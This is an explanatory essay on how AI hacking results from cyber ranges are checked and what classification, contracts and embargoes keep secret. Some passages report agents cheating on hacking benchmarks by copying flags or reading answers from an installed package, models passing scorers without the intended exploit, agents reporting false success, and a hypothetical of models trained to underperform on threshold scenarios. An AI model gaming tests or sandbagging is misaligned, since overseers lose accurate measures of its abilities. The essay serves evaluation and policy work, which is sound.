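# Secrecy and the checking of AI hacking results from cyber ranges

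## What a cyber range result is and what checking it requires

A cyber range is a simulated computer network, isolated from real ones, on which people or software practise attacks or measure how well attacks work. Ranges vary in size from a handful of machines to thousands. Armed forces used them for training and testing defences long before anyone tried AI models on them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre that works mainly for the military, released an early range in 2002, which only the military and some academic groups may use.

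Governments, contractors and AI companies now run AI models on cyber ranges to find out how well the models can break into networks. The public usually learns the outcome from one short statement, the headline claim, such as "solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts". Many of these ranges are closed, which means outsiders cannot obtain the design, software or tasks and therefore cannot test the claim.

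### Who runs cyber ranges

The US Department of Defense operates the National Cyber Range Complex, whose staff build environments that copy the department's own systems. A range that copies a particular real network or plant is called a network replica, and it may share the original's weaknesses. Police forces also use ranges, mostly to train people. *The FBI built a fake town to train agents for cyberattacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes a replica town in Alabama with a hospital, a power company and 200 servers. National laboratories use ranges for work on infrastructure. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used the company's model Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant.

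AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, are newer to the field. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one, and SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes a note from AISI thanking the security contractor for designing and building ranges. Other contractors publish their own results. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks AI models as attackers and calls on the United States to speed up AI offence and defence, a field in which the company sells services. AI companies also build ranges, and OpenAI reports scores on an internal one when it releases a model.

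A single result can involve three organisations, with one building the range, another running the test and a third supplying the model. A checker who wants the range software, the run records and the exact model version may have to ask all three.

### How an AI agent attacks a range

An AI model only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a harness (some testers call it a scaffold), which is a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output to the model. The model and harness together make an AI agent. Testers also give the agent tools, typically a Linux machine with common attack software installed.

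Before the test, evaluators write a scenario that fixes the agent's starting access, its goal, the rules and the possible attack routes. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI's ranges assume an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network, so success on them is not evidence that a model can break in from outside. The information the agent starts with also affects results. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight ranges with 156 internal machines and wrote three versions of the instructions. The barest gives the agent only the address of the entry machine, a fuller one adds a map of the network, and the fullest adds specific known vulnerabilities and hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks, and 46.3% with more concrete hints.

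A run is one attempt by one model at one scenario. Testers cap the number of tokens, units of a few characters each, that the model may process in a run. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an account of tests on an Anthropic model in April 2026, reports a cap of 100 million tokens and notes that performance was still improving at that limit. A run that failed under that cap might therefore have succeeded under a higher one. On a separate set of private tasks, AISI again found that success rose as the cap increased, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

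Models also behave differently from one run to the next, so testers reset the range and repeat the attempt. They then score the runs in different ways. AISI divides the attack on its best-known range into 32 steps and reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of complete takeovers. OpenAI, in its March 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, ran each of 15 scenarios up to 16 times and recorded a "pass" if at least one trial succeeded. This rule is generous, since a model with a 5% chance of success on each of 16 independent trials would pass about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). GPT-5.4 Thinking's combined pass rate of 73% means that it succeeded at least once in 11 of the 15 scenarios, but it may still have failed most of its trials.

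A person or program must also decide whether a run succeeded, because an agent can report success when it has failed. Liu and colleagues' software checks the running systems for evidence before it counts the point.

### Ranges and single hacking puzzles

Many published AI hacking scores come from a simpler kind of test, the capture-the-flag puzzle. The agent connects to a vulnerable server, finds a hidden string of text (the flag) and submits it. The grader only has to compare the submitted string with the correct one. Human players have attempted many of these puzzles in competitions, so testers already have a measure of their difficulty, but players also post solutions online.

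Ghanem listed what the puzzles leave out. Most run only on Linux, while company networks have many Windows machines. A puzzle is at most a few connected containers, each visible from every other, so the agent hardly needs to explore. Puzzles also have few false trails and seldom any monitoring that might catch an intruder. On a range, the agent may have to discover which machines exist, steal a password on one, use it on another, and back out of dead ends.

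The same model can score very differently on the two kinds of test. Irregular, a private security lab, tested GPT-5.4 Thinking before its release. OpenAI reports that the model averaged 88% success on the lab's short network-attack challenges and 11% on its long scenarios, which require planning and recovery from errors. By the time Irregular published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a later OpenAI model averaged 59% on the long scenarios. The gap has narrowed quickly, but a reader who sees only "88% on network attacks" still needs to know which kind of test produced the figure.

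### Three claims that headlines merge

A report that "AI can hack a company network" may rest on any of these claims:

1. The model finished this range *k* times in *n* attempts.
2. The model has the general ability to break into networks of this kind.
3. The model could break into a given real network.

AISI's April 2026 account separates the result from what AISI inferred from it. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI inferred from this that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms.

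Complete records can settle how many attempts succeeded, but the count holds only for the exact set-up tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, under the same name, finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. The count also depends on what the testers treat as an attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says both models solved a harder range "in every completed run". EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an infrastructure fault stopped one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. Leaving out that run makes little difference, since the result is 11 of 11 instead of 11 of 12. Leaving out half the runs would make a large difference, especially if faults tended to stop runs that were going badly.

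The number of successes in ten runs supports only a loose inference about general ability. If each run has the same independent chance of success, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). That interval accounts only for luck on this one network, not for the chance that another network of the same type would have been harder. Failures also need careful interpretation. Claude Mythos Preview at first could not finish AISI's range for industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure was only weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

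Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos finished Booz Allen's test, and that a cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. A ranking of models under one harness may therefore largely reflect the harness. Booz Allen accepts the point and describes the unit of risk as the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy.

The claim about a given real network usually has the least evidence, although it needs the most. OpenAI acknowledges that its range has less clutter than a network people have used for years, which makes the right route easier to find. Newer ranges are harder, and AISI's latest has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. But it is still a simulation, and AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the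 released product. Booz Allen's report states that a leading model can carry out a complete attack "against a real network". Before applying that claim to any other network, a reader would want to know whose network it was, who was defending it and what the agent knew at the start.

Testing a model on an undefended range overstates its capability, while a tight token budget or a crude harness understates it. Because these last two limits can lower scores, OpenAI treats its own as a lower bound on capability.

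### Classified, restricted and unpublished material

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. Only people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work may see it. A tester who holds it may not decide on their own to publish it, even if publication would be useful.

Restricted information is unclassified information that a rule, a contract or an official's decision keeps from the public. Typical examples are information covered by a confidentiality agreement between an evaluator and an AI company, and plans of a water plant that the plant's operator lent to a laboratory. Whether such information can be released depends on the rule or on the consent of whoever imposed the restriction.

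Unpublished material is material that the owner is free to release but has not. A common reason for withholding it is to prevent contamination, in which a model sees the solution in training or looks it up during the test.

One range can hold all three kinds, for example a classified network plan, a vendor's licensed software and a scoring script that nobody has thought to post. Saying that the range is secret therefore rarely fully answers a request for a particular file.

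### Four levels of check

There is no settled standard for what a tester must hand over. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for transparent and reproducible AI tests as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded tests of agents from its guidance, noting that they raise further problems with reliability, harness design and setting up the test environment.

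A checker can work from seven items: the range software, the scenario, the model version, the prompts and tools, the run records, the scoring rule and the number of discarded runs. Which items matter depends on the check. A run record is the full log of a run, including what the model wrote, the commands it gave and their output.

| Check | What the checker does | What the checker needs | What disappears when the range is closed |
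|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing the records | Reads the logs and recounts the score | Run records, scenario, model version, prompts and tools, scoring rule, number of discarded runs | Run records and scenario |
| Reproduction | Runs the same test again on the same range | Range software, scenario, model version, prompts and tools, scoring rule, number of discarded runs | Range software and scenario |
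| Replication | Tests the same claim on a different range built by someone else | A scenario description good enough to build from, model version, prompts and tools, scoring rule, number of discarded runs | Most of the scenario description |
| Comparison with real networks | Sets range results beside results on a real network or a working copy of one | Everything that reproduction needs, plus the network owner's permission | Range software and scenario and, for a network replica, often the identity of the original |

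An audit checks both the count and how the agent achieved it. It can show whether the agent took a real attack route, received help or stumbled on a fault in the range. The logs of a closed range are kept private because they contain machine names, passwords and weaknesses, so publishing them would reveal much of the range. The scoring rule and the number of discarded runs can usually be published without describing the network, so the range being closed is a poor reason on its own to withhold them.

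Reproduction requires more, as Liu and colleagues' open range illustrates. They released the set-ups, the testing software and the complete dataset, and they matched prompts and step limits across the agents they compared. They also found that agents performed inconsistently across repeated runs, so a reproduction has to compare success rates over several runs, and a single failure does not refute the original result. Even with an open range, an outsider may be unable to get the same model, because AISI has tested early versions of models and versions with safeguards disabled.

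Keeping a range closed hinders replication less than other checks, because the checker never needs the original software. But it is hard to know whether two ranges test the same thing. GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts and solved 31.7% of the tasks inside Liu and colleagues' networks. These similar figures measure different things. The first is the share of attempts that completely took over a single network, while the second is the share of separate tasks solved across eight networks, with a different harness and different limits. Without a fair description of the closed scenario, both a match and a mismatch between two ranges are hard to interpret.

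Cyber range results are rarely compared with real networks, even when nothing is secret. In the nearest example, AISI ran an agent in the staging environment of a working research platform, a copy where engineers test changes. The agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that the researcher should not see. Few organisations could do this for a whole network. Ghanem remarked that good staging copies are hard to find because engineers would rather spend their time securing the real system. If the range is a closed replica of a real network, only the network's owner and those the owner admits can make the comparison, and an owner who finds that the attack works on the real network has a strong reason to keep that secret too.

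## Finding out what is withheld and under which rule

Who could release a closed range's run records, and when, depends on whether the records are classified, restricted or merely unpublished. An AI company cannot release a classified file, and a security agency usually cannot waive a contractor's promise to an AI company.

It is more useful to ask the tester which rule applies, who applied it, and what date or event ends the restriction than to rely on the tester's own wording, since a word such as "sensitive" can mean almost anything. The tester can usually answer these questions without describing the network.

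### What US officials may classify

US classification rules still come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a notice from the office that oversees the classification system, names the order as the source of the current rules. A later order, described in ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data*, told agencies to look for policies that cause over-classification and recommend changes, but it left the standard for classifying information the same.

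The standard has four conditions:

1. An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information falls into one of eight listed categories.
4. The official can identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause.

An AI company therefore cannot classify its own test results, and a range that it designs and pays for itself normally falls outside the order. But if a contractor working for an agency produces something it believes needs classification, it must protect the material and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide. During that time, the result can be withheld even though no official has classified it.

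Officials classify information as Confidential if they expect its disclosure to cause damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, they must leave it unclassified.

Several of the eight categories fit cyber ranges. The closest match for a network replica is "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures", if they relate to national security. Intelligence methods would cover a scenario that copies how a spy agency breaks into networks. Military plans and operations would cover a rehearsal for a real mission. "Scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" is the broadest category and could cover an AI model's measured hacking ability, even on an invented network. This matters now because the Federal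 Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models.

Information from foreign governments is a separate category, and officials must presume that unauthorised disclosure of it causes damage. If the UK's AISI gave a US agency a result in confidence, the agency could not decide on its own to publish it, even if no US official saw any harm in doing so.

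#### Harmless facts that become secret together

Officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that the separate facts do not, and that connection itself meets the standard for classification. This rule on compilations matters a great deal for range reports. A product's name, version number and known flaws may all be on the vendor's website, but an attacker with a list of the products that one air base runs would know which published flaws to try there.

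The rule requires the official to point to the extra connection. This helps a requester, because removing the fact that creates the connection should allow the rest to be released. In this example, deleting the name of the base may be enough.

#### What classification may not hide

The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. For example, an agency may not classify the number of discarded runs to hide the range's repeated breakdowns, or classify a contractor's poor result to protect the contractor's sales.

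These bans are weaker in practice than their wording suggests, because they depend on the official's purpose, which outsiders seldom see, and because the same file may contain both an embarrassing failure and a real weakness. They work best against a blanket refusal, where a requester can ask why a bare count of failed runs would damage national security.

A separate rule bars the classification of basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". A general finding, such as that agents succeed more often when testers allow them more tokens, could reasonably qualify, but an attack on a copy of a weapons network almost certainly would not. Most AI range tests fall between these two cases, and an agency can reasonably argue that measuring the ability to break into networks is applied work on a security problem.

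#### Markings, dates and appeals

A properly classified document shows its level, who classified it, the reason, the instructions for declassification and which portions are classified. A reader with a redacted copy may be able to identify the exact category from these details, although an agency can leave them out if they would themselves reveal a secret. When only a small part of a document is classified, the order directs agencies to put that part in a separate annex whenever practicable. This suits a range report, because the score and the method can go in the main text and the network details in the annex.

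No information may stay classified indefinitely. The official must set a date or event for release. If no earlier date or event is possible, the default is 10 years, which can be extended to 25. Records of permanent historical value open automatically at the end of their 25th year, with exceptions that include current vulnerabilities of infrastructure. An AI result from 2026 that opens in 2036 will be mainly of historical interest. For a range, an event is often a better choice than a date. If the secret is a flaw in a particular control system, for example, the official could tie release to the system's replacement.

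People who already have authorised access may challenge a classification, and agencies must protect them from retribution. Outsiders can ask for a declassification review of a document if they can describe it well enough for the agency to find it. Appeals from both processes go to an interagency panel, which had over 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, according to ISOO. More than half were there because an agency had missed its deadline. Freedom-of-information requests are a separate route, but an agency may refuse to confirm that a record exists if its existence is classified.

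A classified document stays classified after it leaks. If a newspaper prints a classified score, the officials who hold the original are still not allowed to confirm it, so their silence is not evidence that the newspaper got it wrong.

### Classification guides for cyber ranges

Most people who mark a document as classified look up its subject in a security classification guide, a list that an authorised official has approved, and copy the level given there. They make no fresh judgement about the damage disclosure could cause. The Federation of American Scientists counted more than two thousand such guides in use when Obama signed the order, and called them the "detailed operating instructions" of the system. The guide usually determines which sentences an author may publish about a range result.

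Security classification guides exist for US military ranges. The U.S. Army's *Performance Work Statement (PWS) for National Cyber Range Complex (NCRC)* (2017), a draft contract for running the complex, requires the contractor to follow an "NCRC Security Classification Guide". *Cyberspace Range Planning and Operations* (2022), a Department of the Air Force manual, orders two of the department's commands to write and maintain guides for the ranges they own. The manual is public, but the guides for the complex and the Air Force ranges don't appear to be. Contractors can sometimes get guides for a particular programme on request. DARPA's *SABER* (2025), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, gave bidders a deadline for requesting one.

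The draft contract shows that a test on a "classified range" may not have been run at the range's highest classification level. The complex's facilities can work at levels up to Top Secret and above, with special controls for intelligence material, but each can also host up to eight separate events at once at different classification levels. The U.S. Army also required unclassified engineering testbeds alongside the classified range. It is therefore worth asking at what level the particular event was classified.

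The nearest public substitute for a range guide is older and broader. The Department of Defense's *Information Operations (IO) Security Classification Guidance* (2005), which the department released under the Freedom of Information Act, covers computer network attack along with electronic warfare, deception and other activities. It treats the following as unclassified:

- the department's general interest in these activities
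- the fact that it is developing offensive capabilities
- the fact that it pursues research in the field

Text about a network attack capability is classified at least Secret once it identifies particular technologies, techniques, targets or concepts. Specific weaknesses of the department's systems are also at least Secret, except for known flaws in widely sold commercial products. Publicly known flaws should stay unclassified, but authors must consider classification when they compile them into a list for a specific organisation or network.

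The guidance predates the 2009 order and AI agents, and a current range guide may be stricter or looser, but it gives a requester a reasonable starting point. A success rate with no technique or target attached looks much more like the general facts on the unclassified list than like the specific ones classified Secret or higher. The Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022) makes a similar distinction. It is unclassified because its guidance is generic and its scenarios are notional, and it warns that details of any specific system would probably require restriction or classification.

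### Unclassified information that officials still withhold

The Department of Defense's training sheet *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security* tells staff that unclassified data still needs clearance before release. An unclassified report may therefore be unavailable because it is awaiting clearance, even if no one has objected to its contents.

Much of the rest is controlled unclassified information, or CUI. This is information that the government holds, or that someone else holds on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. The Defense Sciences Office's *Controlled Unclassified Information Guide* (2025), from a branch of DARPA, shows how an agency applies the label. It lists five categories, of which four could easily catch a range report:

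- technical information with military or space applications
- information under export controls
- a company's proprietary business information
- operations security, meaning unclassified facts that could indicate the government's intentions, capabilities or activities

The fifth category is budget data. Each entry in the guide gives a reason, usually a statute or regulation, and the audience allowed to see the material. An official who cites CUI should be able to give both. Operations security deserves the closest questioning, because almost any test result could count as an indicator of a capability. Authorised holders can challenge a CUI label, as they can a classification, but they must keep protecting the information until the agency decides.

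The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 can protect information that private owners of infrastructure voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security. If a water company submits details of its weaknesses and the submission qualifies, the department must keep it out of freedom-of-information releases. The company can still publish its own plans, and the Act does not stop others from obtaining the same facts by another lawful route. If the company lent its plans directly to a laboratory for a network replica and never submitted them to the department, the Act does not apply. The laboratory is then withholding the plans under its contract with the company, and the company can release the laboratory from that obligation.

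### British tiers and secrecy offences

The British government sorts its information into three tiers: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. OFFICIAL is the lowest, with no unclassified tier below it, and covers most of what government does, including routine business. OFFICIAL material that needs more care is also marked SENSITIVE. An OFFICIAL marking on a range report therefore does not show that anyone thought its release would harm national security, though American readers in particular may assume it does.

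Criminal liability depends on the subject of the information and the likely effect of disclosing it, not on how the file is marked. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, civil servants and government contractors commit an offence if they make a damaging disclosure, without authority, about defence, international relations, or security and intelligence. Members of the intelligence services can commit an offence without any proof of damage. The Act also covers information whose disclosure would be likely to result in a crime, which might include a working attack route against a real plant.

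AISI is part of a government department, so its staff are civil servants, and a company that builds ranges for it would ordinarily be a government contractor. The Act gives neither a public interest defence. Anyone who wants a range detail released needs to ask for official authorisation. Pressing an individual researcher puts that person at legal risk and is unlikely to work.

### Contracts, licences and embargoes

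AI companies often give testers early models, or versions with the safeguards switched off, on condition that they keep them confidential. Governments accept such conditions too. Under the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, agencies can have up to 30 days' access to advanced models before other trusted partners receive them, subject to nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements between NIST and both Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. When a government tester publishes nothing about a model, a contract may be the reason, so the lack of published results is little evidence of how the model performed.

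The terms of an agreement affect how far published results can be trusted. Some agreements let the company remove confidential details from a report. Others may require the company's approval before the tester publishes anything, which would let the company approve only good results. A tester that publishes under either kind of agreement should state which kind it signed. Because the company can waive its rights, anyone seeking release of withheld material should ask both the company and the tester.

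Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A contractor's harness or scenario library could qualify. Federal employees face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets without authority, and the Defense Sciences Office requires staff to coordinate any release of proprietary information with its owner. But trade secret law does not forbid others to work out the same thing independently, so researchers who cannot reproduce a result with the contractor's materials may still try to replicate it with their own.

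Realistic company networks contain commercial operating systems and security products, and the software licences may let the range's owner run them but not hand out copies. The owner can often still publish the configuration files and a list of products, so others can buy the software and rebuild the machines. A few licences also forbid publishing performance tests without the vendor's consent, and that could cover a claim that an agent got past a named security product.

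An embargo applies when an agent finds a previously unknown flaw in real software. Researchers normally tell the vendor first and wait for a fix before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, popularized a 90-day deadline. An embargo is one of the easiest reasons for withholding information to check because it should have an approximate end date, so a tester who still cites one two years later should explain why.

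If no law, contract, licence or embargo applies, the material is unpublished by choice, and the person to persuade is the range's owner.

### What AI laws let companies redact

AI companies now publish some cyber results because laws require safety reports, and those laws specify what the companies may redact. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws.

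Under SB 53, a developer that redacts text must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The first duty is more useful to someone checking a range result. If a company writes "We removed the names of three products under embargo," a reader knows what kind of evidence is missing. Without an explanation, the reader can't tell whether the company removed a failed test. But SB 53 asks for summaries, so a company that leaves range details out of its summary from the start has made no redaction that it must explain.

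The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each of their riskiest models, which they may redact only where national security law requires them to. They publish a summarised version only if, and as far as, it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove from it material that would weaken their safety measures or expose sensitive commercial information.

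California gives the public an explanation of what is missing, while the European code gives most of the missing material to a regulator, the AI Office. A reader in Europe who cannot see the range evidence can at least ask whether the office has it.

### One range report, line by line

An invented example shows how these rules combine. A contractor tests a commercial AI model for the US military on a replica of a water plant at a base. The contractor's draft report covers the kinds of content that the U.S. Army wanted in a final event report, including the configuration of the environment, the results and an explanation of them. The middle column gives the rule most likely to apply, although a real guide could lead to a different answer.

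| Sentence in the draft | Rule to check | What can probably appear |
|---|---|---|
| "In September 2026 we tested an AI agent on a military cyber range." | Ordinary clearance before release | The whole sentence |
| "The range copied the water plant at Base X." | Classification: infrastructure vulnerabilities, compilation | "The range copied a real industrial network." |
| "The plant runs Product A, version 4.1, which has a publicly known flaw." | Classification: compilation | "The range contained publicly known flaws in commercial software." |
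| "The agent reached the pumps through a maintenance account that also exists at the base." | Classification: specific vulnerability, probably at least Secret | Nothing |
| "It also found an unknown flaw in Product B." | Embargo, and classification if the base uses Product B | Nothing until a fix is available |
| "The AI company supplied Model C with its safeguards disabled." | Confidentiality agreement | The whole sentence, if the company consents |
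| "Annex 1 contains the prompts from our harness." | Trade secret, CUI | A general description of the harness |
| "The agent reached the pumps in 4 of 12 completed runs. We discarded 2 others after range faults." | Classification: capabilities or vulnerabilities | Both sentences, with "its goal" in place of "the pumps" |
| "Success rose when we raised the token cap." | Classification: scientific matters, subject to the rule on basic research | The whole sentence |

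The public version might then read: "In September 2026 we tested Model C, with its safeguards disabled, on a copy of a real industrial network containing publicly known flaws. The agent reached its goal in 4 of 12 completed runs. We discarded 2 others after range faults. Success rose when we raised the token cap." The rest can go into a classified annex, except for the harness prompts, which need protection only because they are the contractor's property.

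The contractor can include either the name of the base or the success rate in the public version, but not both, because together they reveal that an AI agent can take over a particular base's water supply. The success rate is far more useful to anyone judging the model. The model's name is also valuable, but publishing it depends on a company's consent instead of an official's decision. Without the name, the report describes "a commercial AI model", and nobody outside can connect the result to a product.

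An official might still want to classify the success rate, arguing that it shows how well the military's AI agents work. That argument is stronger if the agent is a weapon under development than if it is a commercial model that foreign governments can also buy and test. In either case, the official must be able to describe the damage that releasing the number would cause even after the base, the technique and the flaws have been removed.

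## Deciding which details need to stay secret

The rules on secrecy leave much to the judgement of officials and plant owners, who cannot sensibly make a single decision for a whole cyber range. One folder may hold both the address of every controller in a real pumping station and the number of times a model tried to reach them. An intruder would want the addresses but have little use for the number of attempts.

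It is better to decide on secrecy separately for each part of a test. The most disputed parts are the layout copied from a real network, unpatched vulnerabilities, working attack code, run records, the prompts and tools that raise a model's performance, solutions and scoring keys, capability thresholds, and overall scores. A capability threshold is a score at which a developer or government applies stricter safeguards. For each part, a tester needs to know who gains from disclosure, how long the hazard lasts, and which check outsiders lose if the part stays secret. The tester should count only what disclosure adds to what people can already find. For example, publishing a break-in technique from a secret log adds little danger if a standard hacking manual already describes it.

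### The water plant experiment

The experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, is the most useful public example of an AI agent on an infrastructure range. PNNL runs several working scale models for CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian infrastructure from cyberattack. It built one of them, a water treatment plant, with real pumps, valves, tanks and sensors, and with programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run such machinery. A few processes have stand-ins, such as LEDs instead of ultraviolet lamps. The model can reproduce an overflowing tank, badly treated water, and operators who have lost track of what the plant is doing.

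PNNL describes the equipment as representative of a typical US plant and does not name a specific plant that it copies. On the public evidence, the model is not a network replica in the strict sense, and its layout would not reveal how any particular town's water supply is set up.

In summer 2025 the researchers used it to test an agent called ALOHA, which combines Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with the laboratory's own harness. ALOHA works alongside Caldera, an open-source program for rehearsing attacks. A person describes a known attack in plain English, and the agent turns the description into commands and runs them. Defenders can then strengthen the system and have the agent attack again, in an isolated offline environment, to test the new protection. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that the water plant test involved an attack of more than 100 steps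 and took three hours instead of the weeks needed with the usual methods.

In one run, the tool the researchers had written to bypass User Account Control, a Windows security feature, failed. According to Anthropic, Claude then used a different bypass that was already publicly known. Loc Truong, the project's leader, said in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* that a broken network connection had stopped the agent from downloading a file prepared for that step, and that it reached the objective without the file.

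The public knows the model, the approximate date, the general design of the harness, the length of the attack, the time it took and one anecdote. PNNL and Anthropic have not published the network layout, the run records, the prompts, ALOHA's code, the number of runs or the success rate.

The missing numbers matter because the three accounts differ on what took three hours. Anthropic writes that the agent reconstructed the attack in that time, PNNL that defending against it took that long, and SIGNAL Media that ALOHA completed the attack sequences. PNNL estimates that the work would normally take several weeks, but there is no account of a human team attempting the same job for comparison. Stating when the clock started and stopped, and how many runs there were, would clear up most of this, and it is hard to see how either detail would help an attacker.

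The researchers have explained only why the code is unavailable, and their reasons are mostly administrative. Truong would like to make ALOHA open source, but a release has to go through the laboratory's commercialisation office, proving that software is safe to release takes a long time, and permission sometimes never comes. His colleague Kristopher Willis was more reluctant to promise a release. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026) describes the announcement as a likely sign that the government has made more progress than it is showing. That may be right, but the lack of detail would be the same if the programme had made very little progress.

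### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is most justified when a range copies a real site. A digital twin is a computer model that can receive live data from the object it represents. According to NIST's *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025), an attacker who takes over such a twin has "total access to all data about the instrumented object". Most ranges have no live feed, so a stolen replica shows the site only as it was when copied. But even that saves an intruder the slow work of mapping the real network, which is when defenders have their best chance of noticing the intrusion.

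Attackers want replicas of their targets' networks. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* describes files on Expedition Cloud, a platform that a Chinese company built for practising attacks on replicas of foreign power and transport networks. One team maps the replica, a second team attacks it, and both can repeat the exercise under the same conditions. Outside experts were highly confident that the files were genuine, although the files don't identify the customer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned that Chinese hacking teams might rehearse on replicas of their targets' networks. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told The Record that rehearsal shortens the time attackers need inside the real network. A laboratory that published an exact replica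 of a power company's network would save attackers from having to build one.

AI also widens the group of people who could use such a replica. IANS's *Hackers Used Anthropic’s Claude to Target Mexican Water Utility, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a real attack in which Claude, without prior knowledge of the site, allegedly found a path from a utility's office computers towards its control systems and then tried passwords on a vulnerable interface. Plant owners used to be partly protected because few hackers understood industrial equipment, but they can rely on that less now.

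Run records raise a different problem because they show how an attack was carried out as well as the network's layout. Expedition Cloud records network traffic, system activity and the operators' decisions, and the documents treat these logs as the main product of an exercise. Logs can also train better agents. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project, CTF-Dojo, which trained agents on 486 records of successful runs and raised their scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. A large archive of successful attacks on realistic networks might be even more useful to anyone building an offensive agent.

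Deleting the commands from a record may not make it safe. Willis said that ALOHA can rebuild the techniques in the Conti ransomware group's leaked playbook, a document of 30 or 40 pages, in about an hour, even though the translated text contains wrong commands. He said the same work had taken a person 20 to 30 days. If an agent can work from a badly translated manual, it can probably work from a careful prose account of a successful run. In that case, the detailed narrative that scientific readers would like to see is almost as sensitive as the log.

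The argument about thresholds is plausible but has much less evidence behind it. If a government required extra safeguards for any model that finishes a named scenario in half its runs, a developer who knew this could train its model to do poorly on that scenario while leaving its general hacking ability intact. A hostile state could instead use the threshold as a training target. Neither seems to have been documented for a cyber threshold. The nearest evidence comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its private version of a hacking benchmark, several models satisfied the automatic scorer without using the intended vulnerability. This shows that a score can fail to reflect the ability it is meant to measure even when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

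### Contamination in cyber tests

Contamination is the best-measured reason for secrecy. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested the same kinds of AI agents on an established public collection of hacking puzzles and in five live contests, where the puzzles were new. The agents solved 14.4% of the public puzzles and 6.3% of the new ones. Some of that gap may be due to harder contests, so the researchers also ran two tests on the public collection alone.

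In the first, they gave an agent web search, and its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Some of the gain was legitimate, because searching is a normal part of hacking. But the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which involved copying the flag from an outside source. One agent installed the software package that distributes the puzzles and read the answer out of it.

In the second, they told agents without web search not to use any prior knowledge of the task. Successes fell from 49 in 360 attempts to 35. The instruction may also have discouraged the agents from using ordinary security knowledge, which weakens the drop as evidence of memorisation.

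Other measurements are lower. CAISI searched its logs for cases where agents had solved puzzles in Cybench, another public collection, by finding the answer online. It found three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for o3, and warned that its search could have missed others. Milner and colleagues examined 1,056 recovered flags and classed only nine as recalled from training. Their method would miss cases where a model remembered how to solve a puzzle and then carried out the steps, which is probably more common than recalling the flag itself.

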